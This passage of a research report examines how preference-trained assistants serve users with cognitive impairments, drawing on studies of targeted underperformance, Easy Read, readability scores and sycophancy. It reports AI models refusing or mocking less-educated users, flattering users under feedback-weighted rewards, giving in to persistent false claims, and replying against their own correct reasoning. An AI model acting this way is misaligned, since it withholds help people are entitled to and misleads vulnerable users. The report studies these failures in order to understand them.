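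When the minority makes 5% of requests, a cue must be almost 13 times as common in its requests as in the majority's before the reward model scores the plain answer higher. Suppose such clipped messages make up 60% of the minority's requests and 5% of the majority's, because many people type that way on a phone. Out of 1,000 requests, 30 clipped ones come from the minority and about 48 from the majority. The minority supplies 39% of the relevant comparisons, and the dense answer still wins just over half of them.

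An explicit statement such as "I have aphasia" would easily pass that threshold if the pool included raters with aphasia. If it didn't, the reward model learns what other people imagine would suit someone with aphasia. They may well guess that the answer should be short, but they may also guess that it should be cheerful and skip the part about appealing. A direct request for short sentences is safer, because any rater can see whether the answer uses them.

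Assistants respond to how people write, though not always helpfully. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of non-native English, found that poorly organized requests tend to get less organized answers, and that requests with a narrower vocabulary get answers with a narrower vocabulary. Oddly, requests with better grammar and mechanics tended to get less proficient answers, while the surface form of the answers depended only weakly on how fluent the request was. Second-language writing is only a proxy for writing with a cognitive impairment, but these findings are still worrying. Someone with a brain injury may benefit from simpler words, though a disorganized answer would serve them badly.

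### Worse answers for some simulated users

The best-known test of whether models serve some people worse varies users' education and English proficiency, which this report treats as proxies for cognitive impairment. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all since superseded. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of an imaginary user, or appeared without one as a control. The users included a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, a Russian villager with little schooling and imperfect English.

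On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when given a biography of a less educated user than when given no biography. On SciQ, the results varied by model, and accuracy fell most for users with both little education and limited English.

These biographies differed in much more than education, so the researchers also ran a version with matched pairs, in which the language was very similar and the hobbies identical. The results on SciQ, in percent correct, were:

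| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude shows the predicted pattern, with a large drop for the less educated Iranian user. GPT-4 shows no significant difference, which suggests that its losses in the main experiment may have had more to do with how the biographies were written. (GPT-4 did score two to three points lower on SciQ with another set of low-education biographies.) Llama 3 did much worse with every biography, including those of highly educated users, so much of its drop may just reflect a small model's difficulty with irrelevant text before the question.

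Refusals were also concentrated in one model and one kind of user. Across both datasets, Claude failed to pick an answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.61% when given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 rarely refused and showed no comparable increase. In one case Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it gave other users the correct answer.

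While studying refusals, the researchers also examined Claude's language by hand and found condescending, patronizing or mocking wording in 43.74% of its responses to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some of these responses seem clearly mocking, but others look more like confusion about who is speaking. When asked about investing, for example, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", as if it were playing Alexei. The user biographies were close to caricatures, which the researchers acknowledge may have exaggerated the results.

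The experiment shows that a user's description of himself could cause a leading 2024 model to withhold an answer it was able to give. The description did not mention cognitive impairment, and no real users took part.

No direct replication on the leading models of late 2026 seems to exist. The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), addresses a different question. It collected more than 24,000 responses from two smaller open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, and varied whether a user stated an identity, such as being Black or Singaporean, or only wrote the instruction in a matching dialect. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics.

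Stating that the user was Black increased refusals and moved the answers further from the original Wikipedia text. When dialect was the only cue, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the original than with standard American English, though more negative in tone. Small models, at least, were therefore still giving some users worse service in 2026, but this depended on naming the group. If the same holds for disability, a user who writes haltingly may get better treatment than one who mentions a diagnosis.

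### How models portray people with intellectual disabilities

*Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026) tests what models write about people with intellectual disabilities, not what models tell them. The researchers, who worked with Special Olympics and Oregon State University, had five popular models write roughly 25,000 short stories set in everyday situations, such as crossing a street, shopping or working. Half the stories were about a person with an intellectual disability and half about someone with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*.

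GPT-4-Turbo then analyzed the stories for signs of bias. All five models tended to portray people with intellectual disabilities as more dependent, more childlike and more in need of supervision. The characters were often younger, even when the request gave no age. Many were presented as inspiring for doing something ordinary, and other characters were more hesitant to include them. Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026) reports that in some cases stories about people with intellectual disabilities were more than 100 times as likely to have a paternalistic tone.

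That ratio needs careful interpretation because a tiny comparison figure can make it huge. If one ordinary story in 1,000 is paternalistic, 100 times as many is one in ten. The grader, a language model, may also be more likely to label a story paternalistic if it mentions a disability. Some difference is realistic, since many people with intellectual disabilities get help with shopping or travel. But realism can't explain why the characters are younger, since people with intellectual disabilities grow up like everyone else.

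The same model writes the stories and the advice, so the study makes it more plausible that an assistant would patronize a user, though it doesn't show that one would. A model that readily writes characters as childlike, with a supervisor nearby, may tell an adult to ask their carer when it should tell them how to appeal.

Ordinary safety filters probably wouldn't catch this. *ABLEist* (2025) examined texts that models wrote about job candidates, some of whom had disabilities. Two widely used tools for detecting harmful content, Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation tool, flagged none of the subtle harms the researchers found, such as praising a candidate as an inspiration. Perspective and similar tools screen mainly for abuse, and text like this usually has a kind tone.

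### What else could cause worse service

None of this shows that preference training is to blame. Pooling should lead a model to give everyone the answer the majority likes, even when it doesn't suit them. But the model Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested gave different users different answers to a question that has the same right answer for everyone. Their experiment supports the prediction of worse service but provides little evidence that pooling is the reason.

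Text from the first stage of training is a strong alternative explanation. In 2022, researchers at Penn State found significant implicit bias against disabled people in every language model and algorithm they tested. People with intellectual disabilities write few of the books and web pages used in training, so models presumably learn about them mainly from relatives, professionals, charities and strangers. Filtering can worsen such a shortage. Haq and Saldías cite work showing that automated quality filters disproportionately remove African American Language, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

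On this account, preference training may hide bias more than create it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still make biased associations on indirect tests. Raters would readily reject an answer that insults disabled people, but they are much less likely to notice that a character in a pleasant story is 19 when she could have been 50.

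Safety rules explain the refusals more convincingly. Haq and Saldías think that safety training makes models react to identity words themselves, which would explain why the models they tested refused users who stated an identity more often than users who wrote in a dialect. With less educated foreign users, the 2024 Claude model avoided topics including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and weapons, all of which a cautious developer might restrict. The difference between companies also supports this explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic both used human preferences but only Anthropic's model refused these users so often.

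Some evidence also counts against preference training. Haq and Saldías cite a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about four percentage points less accurate on African American Language and often scored it lower. This is close to what we would expect if pooled ratings disadvantage people unlike the raters. But developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the bias may come from the text that model was trained on. Chalkidis cites a comparison by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models tuned on preferences tend to reflect the opinions of well-educated, high-income, liberal Americans, while untuned models are closer to the opinions of lower-income and moderate groups. This suggests that tuning moves a model's opinions toward those of people like the raters, but it doesn't show whether tuning also affects the quality of help.

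The simplest way to separate these causes would be to compare one model's answers to the same requests before preference training, after it, and after retraining on ratings from people with cognitive impairments. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to treat pooling as a likely cause of answers that are too dense or too long for these users. It is a much weaker explanation for wrong answers, refusals and condescension.

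### Whether to disclose an impairment

Users can get answers somewhat less fitted to the average rater by disclosing their condition, but the model may then apply whatever it associates with that condition to them. Renee Manfredi, an athlete leader from Hawaii, told Special Olympics in response to the Coffey study, "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that."

The most relevant experiment is *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025), which tested 21 models on 234 ordinary questions and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. Another model graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Mentioning a sensory or cognitive disorder lowered the grade by at least 5% in 36% of comparisons with the original question. The figure was 37% for learning disorders and 41% for genetic and developmental ones.

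These figures count only the pairs that got worse. Random variation in grades would lower many answers a little and raise about as many, so 36% doesn't by itself mean that answers were worse on average. Panda and colleagues do report a significant average drop for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that mention visual impairment. Many of the questions are also about disabled people rather than from them, such as how parents can support a child's education at home. Adding a disability makes that question harder, which may explain some of the loss in quality. In a preliminary trial, instructing the models to take the disability into account improved the answers, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

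A good response to a user who discloses a cognitive impairment would change the form of the answer but keep its substance. If a woman writes that she has a learning disability and that her landlord is raising the rent, she should get the same options as anyone else, including how to challenge the increase, in shorter sentences and perhaps one step at a time. If the assistant only told her to talk to her support worker, the answer would be shorter and kinder in tone, but the assistant would be treating her diagnosis as evidence that she can't handle the matter herself. The Mental Capacity Act's presumption of capacity is a sensible rule for assistants too.

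For many users the best compromise is probably to describe what they need without naming their condition. An assistant can learn more about how to write from "Use short sentences. Give me one step at a time. Don't leave out any of my choices" than from "I have a learning disability", and it has less reason to rely on stereotypes. The finding that stated identities did worse than dialect gives this some indirect support, but the studies described here didn't test it with people who have cognitive impairments.

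To get answers that suit them, users also have to know what helps them, put it into words and remember to say it each time. Most people with mild cognitive impairment don't know they have it. Someone with dementia may know what they need one day and not mention it the next. A supporter could help write the instructions once and save them in the assistant's settings, as long as the user agrees to them and can change them later.

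Sometimes the diagnosis itself matters. A woman with dementia who asks whether a new medicine is safe for her may need to mention her diagnosis, since some drugs make confusion worse, and leaving it out to avoid being patronized could be dangerous. She might not want it to affect an answer about lending money to her grandson. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned in 2024 that features that remember users between conversations could spread unequal treatment in this way. A saved request for short sentences carries less risk than a saved diagnosis because it concerns how she reads, not what she can decide.

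## Why a liked answer may not be an understood one

Charities and public services have written simplified documents by hand for decades, and researchers have tested whether readers with cognitive impairments understand them better. The results are less encouraging than the documents' popularity suggests. They also raise a problem for preference training, because a reader can find a text easier without understanding it any better.

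### What the guidelines ask for

Plain language is writing that its intended readers can find, understand and use. Easy Read is stricter and is written mainly for people with intellectual disabilities. An Australian study, *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?*, lists the usual features of Easy Read: simple words, short sentences, little punctuation, bullet points, large print, extra white space and pictures that support the text.

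Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues summarize the European Easy-to-Read guidelines in *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments*. The guidelines add rules about content: each sentence should carry one idea, the same thing should have the same name throughout, and abstract points need concrete examples. A text can carry the official European label only if people with cognitive impairments have worked on it with experts.

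Easy Read also often leaves things out. In the French children's books that Ledoyen and colleagues collected, the Easy-to-Read version cut the average page from 103 words to 46. A plain-language lease should still contain every obligation, but an Easy Read lease half as long probably can't, so someone has to decide which obligations the tenant doesn't need to see.

Writers of Easy Read material don't agree on the rules for writing it. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies, which together cited 20 different guidance documents. Nine studies that described writing such material mentioned no guidance.

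### Whether readers understand more

People with intellectual disabilities mostly like Easy Read. In the studies Wilson and colleagues reviewed, these readers reported better understanding and more confidence, though some participants in one study thought the material belonged "in the bin". Evidence that they actually understood more is limited. The median study included seven people with intellectual disabilities, and only four were experiments that measured what people learned.

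One of the four was a pilot in which participants answered every question correctly with help, but nobody had checked what they knew beforehand. Another found that participants gained knowledge and kept it for six months, but supporters were present during and after the program and may have caused the gains. A third compared each participant's scores under different conditions. It found that Easy Read helped and that having someone explain it usually helped more, although the explanation lowered scores in 17% of cases.

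The fourth was a randomized trial, which Buell and colleagues (2019) describe in *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification*. Sixty adults with intellectual disabilities read about 280 words on food and health. Half got simple wording and half got complex wording, and within each half a researcher explained the text to some readers but not to others. Everyone then answered eight questions, for a maximum of 28 points. The average scores were:

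| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wording | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Complex wording | 14.7 | 12.9 |

Neither simpler wording nor an explanation made a significant overall difference to scores. Among people who got an explanation, those with the simple text did significantly better than those with the complex one, but only after the researchers adjusted for vocabulary. Buell and colleagues suggest that adding an explanation to a hard text may just have given readers more to process. Readers' vocabulary predicted scores much better, accounting for about 47% of the variation.

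This null result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from simpler wording. The researchers sized the trial to detect a very large effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one point worse to 4.3 points better on a 28-point scale. A four-point improvement would be well worth having. The simple text was also still too hard for many participants, because it suited a reading age of eight or nine and their average was about seven.

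Both texts in the trial had the large print, pictures and bullet points of Easy Read, so the trial also did not compare Easy Read with an ordinary leaflet. The complex text required a university reading level, and the researchers modeled it on the hardest "easy read" health documents they could find from the English Department of Health. Such documents may be fairly common. Wilson and colleagues cite two analyses that put the average reading age of existing Easy Read health material at 13 to 14, compared with the reading age of eight recommended in recent research.

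Some of the standard advice may also be wrong. The department advises in its guidelines that "repetition is better than variety", but Buell and colleagues cite a study in which repeating nouns and verbs was associated with lower comprehension. In another study they cite, familiar connecting words such as "because" and "but" helped readers draw inferences. An assistant that splits every sentence in two may therefore be removing connecting words that help readers.

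Easier wording can come with a bossier tone. *Easy read health information for people with intellectual disabilities* (2024) found that Easy Read versions often used less empowering and less inclusive language. According to *How do Australian mental health services use easy read*, mainstream inpatient units mostly used Easy Read to keep patients calm by telling them about routines and expectations. Services that regularly worked with people with intellectual disabilities used it to help them make decisions, which is much closer to what a supporter should do.

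### What the scores measure

Testing readers takes time, so researchers often use a formula instead. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) surveyed language-technology papers on plain-language summaries and found that the most popular readability measure was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) - 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a text that scores 8 should suit an eighth-grader. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the score unchanged, and deleting the word "not" from a warning changes it by only a fraction of a grade. It also doesn't account for layout and pictures, which Easy Read partly depends on.

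Readability formulas can score a text as easier when readers understand it less well. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked 150 online workers without medical training to read summaries of medical research for *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* The machine-written summaries scored as significantly easier than the human-written ones on three readability formulas, and readers rated the two kinds about the same. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The summaries from a model told to put simplicity first got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

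Guo and colleagues also tried ten other automatic metrics, several of which count the words a summary shares with a model answer. Only one, based on answering questions from the text, significantly predicted how well people understood it.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't clearly solve the problem. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts' scores for 360 simplified German sentences with those of three small language models. The correlation was 0.77 for preserving meaning but only 0.28 for simplicity. The experts gave anything from 5 to 100 to texts that the models scored above 80 out of 100 for simplicity. A larger model would probably match the experts more closely, but that might not help the readers who need simple text much. The experts agreed poorly with each other about simplicity, and none of those readers took part in the judging.

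### A test with the intended readers

In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) asked readers with intellectual disabilities themselves. They recruited 18 people aged 18 to 32 from an Austrian educational program for people with intellectual disabilities, and a control group of 18 people without cognitive impairments, mostly current or former students.

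Everyone read twelve German texts on a tablet over three sessions. Each text had three versions: the original, a simplification by trained experts, and a simplification by a language model that the researchers had trained on the experts' work. Nobody saw the same text twice, and the researchers assigned the versions so that equal numbers of people in each group read each one.

The researchers took four measurements. They timed the first reading to get a reading speed, then asked the person to rate the text from very difficult to very easy. They showed the text again with four multiple-choice questions and recorded whether each answer was right and how long it took.

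Readers with intellectual disabilities got 47.5% of the questions right, compared with 92.8% in the control group. Guessing would have produced about 25%. The gap would probably be smaller with the general public, because the control group was mostly students. Everyone in the control group got the same 25 of the 48 questions right, so more than half of the test could not show which version they found easier. A developer who tested an assistant's answers only on fluent readers would have the same trouble telling which answers were easier to understand.

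For readers with intellectual disabilities, questions were hardest to answer about the originals, easiest about the experts' versions, and in between for the machine's versions, though the differences were small. The same readers rated the machine's versions slightly easier than the originals, with a 90% credible interval that excluded zero. But their ratings poorly distinguished the originals from the experts' versions, which followed guidelines that target readers had helped to check and were almost certainly easier. Säuberli and colleagues concluded that, for this group, comprehension questions were the most reliable of the four measures and ratings the least successful.

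The control group, by contrast, rated the machine's versions no easier than the originals, did slightly worse on the questions about them, and read them more slowly. The researchers suspect that the model's grammatical and factual mistakes bothered these readers more. Readers with intellectual disabilities may have responded more to the look of the page, since most of them already knew this style of simplified German.

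The timings also showed that some readers with intellectual disabilities had skimmed or skipped the text, since they apparently read at thousands of words a minute. Neither ratings nor questions would have shown this. They did it more with the originals than with either simplified version, so even a rather poor simplification seems to have had the benefit of keeping people reading.

The comparison favored the machine in one respect. The machine had deleted the answers to 9 of the 48 questions from the text, and the researchers left those questions out of its results. "The text doesn't say" had become the correct answer to them, and counting it would have given the machine an unfair advantage. Leaving them out was reasonable for measuring how difficult the remaining text was, but a reader who needed one of the nine missing facts could not have found it there.

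### What a model would learn from such ratings

A reward model trained on these ratings would have learned to score the machine's versions above the originals, and would have had little basis for scoring the experts' versions above the machine's. The missing facts wouldn't have lowered the machine's ratings, because readers can't mark a text down for leaving out something they never knew about. Showing raters the dense original beside the short version helps only if they can read the original well enough to notice what the short version lacks.

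Careless ratings are a smaller problem than misleading ones. Take the invented minority from the pooling example, four in five of whom prefer the plain answer about the rent increase. Suppose that half the time they skip both answers and choose at random. The plain answer then wins this share of their comparisons:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

The better answer's lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The reward model still ranks that answer higher, though the minority now has even less influence on a pooled score. But if short lines and bullet points make a text feel easier whether or not anyone understands it, the reward model learns to favor that formatting.

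One study of 18 young adults reading German is limited evidence. Participants rated how difficult a text was, which is related to liking an answer but not the same. They could look back at the text while answering questions, so the results are weak evidence of what someone with dementia would remember an hour later. The simplification model was a specialized system much weaker than the assistants of 2026, and Säuberli and colleagues expected newer language models to do better. The finding that machine simplification barely helps probably depends more on the model than the finding that ratings are unreliable, which concerns how people judge texts. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a current assistant.

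### Newer models with the general public

Newer models do help ordinary readers. The largest test, Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 4,563 members of the public to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini, or both. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and between three and six for finance, law and technology.

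Readers of the simplified texts also felt more confident in their answers and found the questions easier, though they still got just over half of them wrong. Confidence rose significantly in five of the six subject areas, including biology and literature, which the researchers don't list among the areas where accuracy improved. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

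An assistant that answers questions may do better than one that only rewrites. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written health summaries. They then asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot questions about three other studies and read summaries the model had tailored to those questions. Average comprehension rose from 9.0 to 9.8 points, and readers rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine scales. Some of the gain could come from practice, since everyone read the expert-written summaries first, or from asking questions rather than from the tailoring.

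On average, readers in this experiment gave higher ratings to the kind of summary they understood better. But a reader's ratings had essentially no correlation with their comprehension. A developer could have used the ratings to choose between the two formats, but not to identify the 13 of 50 readers who did worse with the tailored summaries. This matters for users with cognitive impairments because a format that suits most people can get high ratings even if these users don't understand it.

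Many papers still measure only opinions. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), for instance, readers with scientific backgrounds favored a model's simplifications for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. This is good evidence that they felt they understood more, but nobody tested their comprehension.

### Newer models with the intended readers

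Two small studies from 2026 tried newer AI tools with people who have intellectual disabilities. *MTCAI* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites medical reports under guidelines for people who read below a third-grade level. Its output scored at about second-grade level. Five adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities compared original and simplified reports, and all preferred the simplified ones. The researchers also report a qualitative finding of improved comprehension. This is encouraging, but a study of five people can't show how often the tool helps or what its rewrites leave out.

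In *Towards Accessible Information Retrieval for Children With a Mild Intellectual Disability* (Weijers, Ooms and colleagues, 2026), children explored topics with either a GPT-4o chatbot or Google search. The children understood the chatbot's language well but struggled to write messages to it. This difficulty would not show up in a test where people only read a finished text, yet a child who can't phrase a question won't benefit from a simple answer.

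The same researchers compared GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3 at simplifying text. GPT-4o did better on all five automatic metrics, but a language model used as a judge slightly favored Llama 3. People preferred GPT-4o for its structure, simplicity and trustworthiness, and Llama 3 for being engaging and friendly. A developer could therefore have justified either model by choosing a measure that favored it.

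Researchers working on Easy Read generation, by contrast, can make considerable progress without involving any target readers. Ledoyen and colleagues trained several small models on pages from the French children's books, then evaluated them with automatic metrics and a 36-question form based on the European guidelines. This is a sensible way to test whether a model follows the guidelines, but the trial by Buell and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that following them is enough. The guidelines also require approval from the people who will read the text.

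### A painkiller label

Medicine instructions are a natural use for an assistant that simplifies text. One woman with an intellectual disability told the Australian researchers that tailored Easy Read instructions were useful for taking her medication, especially when she traveled abroad. But a few words in medicine instructions can matter a great deal.

Suppose the label on a box of painkillers reads: "Take two tablets every four to six hours when required for pain, up to a maximum of eight tablets in 24 hours." A man with a mild intellectual disability photographs it and asks an assistant to make it easier to understand. The assistant replies: "Take 2 tablets for pain. You can take 2 more after 4 hours."

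Both sentences agree with the label, and he would probably rate the answer very easy. If his tooth hurts all day, he might take two tablets at eight in the morning, noon, four and eight in the evening, which brings him to the limit of eight. At midnight, four hours later, he follows the answer again and takes two more. The answer has misled him by leaving out the limit.

If the assistant had added "Do not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours," its answer would have a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 1.8. The label's grade is about 9, and the answer without the limit scores 0.6, so the dangerous answer is the most readable by this measure. Asking him a general question such as "What is this medicine for?" wouldn't reveal the problem either. Someone would have to ask him what he would do at midnight.

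Adding a penalty for lost information helps, but the size of the penalty matters. While developing their system, Guidroz and colleagues scored rewrites on readability from 1 to 10 and subtracted points for errors. They subtracted 0.2 points for each claim that had disappeared entirely, so a rewrite that gained one point of readability could lose five claims and end up with the same score. A scoring rule of this kind penalizes a missing dose limit no more than a missing aside. This doesn't mean their system drops warnings, because they used the scores to choose instructions for the model, made the final choice by hand, and were trying to lose as little information as possible.

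The explanations a model adds can also be wrong. *FactPICO* (2024) found that the models of its time became less factual as they wrote more simply. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, an automatic check could support 64% of the explanations GPT-5.2 added, but that share fell to 51% when they gave the model a profile of the reader. The check used only five excerpts from the medical literature for each claim, so many of the unsupported explanations may have been true.

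A leading assistant would probably keep the dose limit when simplifying a label this short. The risk of leaving out a condition seems greater with a four-page leaflet, where the assistant has to choose among dozens and the user has asked for something brief. Even then, it can keep a condition and still write simply. It could do the arithmetic and write: "Take 2 tablets. Wait at least 4 hours before you take 2 more. Do this no more than 4 times in one day and night." That would serve the man with the toothache well. Someone with dementia might understand every word and still not remember at midnight how many tablets they had taken, so they would also need a chart to tick or a person to keep count.

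## Agreeable assistants and users who tend to say yes

An assistant can also mislead people by agreeing with a mistake they have already made. Suppose a man with epilepsy and a mild intellectual disability hasn't had a seizure for a year. He tells an assistant that he must be cured, so he will stop taking his tablets tomorrow. Stopping suddenly can bring on seizures, but a sycophantic assistant congratulates him. Many users would still mention the plan to a doctor or a relative, but someone who tends to go along with what he hears might stop without asking anyone else.

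### How training can reward agreement

Preference training rewards agreement when the people rating the answers like being told they are right. The man would probably give the congratulations a thumbs-up, and if he had a seizure two weeks later, nothing would connect it to that rating.

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together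 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how the balance can tip. Say an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and three points lower on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 - w, the honest answer's overall lead is:

(1 - w) × 1 - w × 3 = 1 - 4w

When feedback has a weight of 10%, the honest answer scores 0.6 points higher than the flattering one. At 40%, it scores 0.6 points lower, so training pushes the assistant toward flattery even though nobody asked for it.

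OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems of this kind block a launch. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT's users in general, so it is good evidence of how a product became more agreeable but little evidence of what happened to users with cognitive impairments.

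### How readily current models give way

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured how long models keep to a correct position when a user won't accept it. A language model played the user, who was mistaken, persistent and impossible to persuade. It wrote a new one-sentence argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations per model the user's opening question assumed a false fact, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In another 100 it assumed a stereotype. A model counted as giving in only if it asserted the user's claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows how often that happened, in percent:

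| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The false-fact columns include two to eight conversations per model in which the model never stated the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes if the test had ended after five turns, but by turn 25 it had given in to one user in five.

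Models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek did not give in until turn 12. Its reasoning at that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Across the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analyzed replies where the model gave in. Teaching these models more facts about the subject would probably do little to stop them from giving in.

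These users were simulated without any memory or language impairment. A person with dementia might return to the same false belief 25 times in an afternoon, but would probably repeat one argument rather than invent new ones. Tang and colleagues found that pre-written challenges produced far fewer failures than adaptive ones, so plain repetition may also produce fewer. Distress may matter more than repetition, since emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with the assistant weakening its position, which happened in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

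The study also included a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, before and after the later stages of training. On stereotypes, the earlier version gave in within 25 turns 8% of the time, compared with 44% for the version trained to follow instructions and 62% for the one trained to reason. The earlier version mostly repeated itself without engaging with the user, and Tang and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the others, so these results don't establish that later training creates sycophancy.

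### Whether sycophantic advice changes decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy may do less harm than people fear. In the study, 1,510 US adults made decisions on matters such as investing, saving and sharing money. Each participant said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favored the participant's leaning. Yet opposite-leaning participants who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't use a chatbot. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that such advice would drive people further apart.

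A version instructed to be more supportive removed this benefit but didn't make choices more extreme than no advice did. Participants also found it slightly less useful, which suggests that users don't always prefer more flattery, though they may still like the amount they get now. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

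Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still picking up useful information. To discount flattery, a user has to know that assistants flatter, remember this during the conversation and judge how much of the praise to ignore. People who used AI less than weekly benefited less, which fits this explanation.

The sample was also a poor guide to users with cognitive impairments. About 59% had a four-year degree, compared with 34% of US adults, and the experiment screened out 13.6% of people for failing too many attention or comprehension checks. Such checks are sensible in an economics experiment, but they would tend to exclude people with cognitive impairments.

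### Why people say yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer yes, or go along with a suggestion, whatever its content. A common way to detect it is to ask a question and later its opposite, such as whether someone is usually happy and whether they are usually sad. Answering yes to both suggests that the person is agreeing regardless of content.

Since the 1980s many researchers have treated acquiescence as a trait of people with intellectual disabilities. Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues (2010), in *Questioning the answer*, describe the main objection, the psychologist Mark Rapley's idea of "pseudo acquiescence". In one of Rapley's recordings, an interviewer has to record "never", "sometimes" or "usually", so a woman called Anne can't just answer no. Anne keeps her answer when the interviewer tries "never?" and then "sometimes?", and rewords it to fit the form only after "or usually". She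 may look on paper like someone who changes her answers to please, but the recording shows that she had already given a good answer and the interviewer wouldn't accept it.

Leading questions can also produce yeses in the general public. In *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, Conrad and colleagues (2025) compared ways of asking survey respondents how they had understood a question. Asking directly about a particular interpretation encouraged people to affirm it, especially if they were younger or less educated. Respondents who got no such prompt volunteered other interpretations over four times as often. Low education, however, is only a proxy for cognitive impairment.

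A study of nursing homes suggests that those yeses can be misleading. In *Strategies to measure nursing home residents' satisfaction and preferences related to incontinence*, Simmons and Schnelle (1999) interviewed 111 residents with incontinence in four ways and observed their care. Direct questions about satisfaction drew the most uniformly favorable answers, although staff provided care infrequently. *Measuring resident satisfaction more accurately*, an article in the trade magazine I Advance Senior Care, calls such questions arguably "worse than useless" for improving care. Low expectations could also explain some of the contentment. Either way, clicking a thumbs-up button is much like answering yes to "Are you satisfied?", and a developer has no observer in the room to check the answer against.

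People with intellectual disabilities therefore acquiesce at different rates depending on what they are asked and how. If badly worded questions cause much of the problem, assistants can still be at fault, because they often word the questions.

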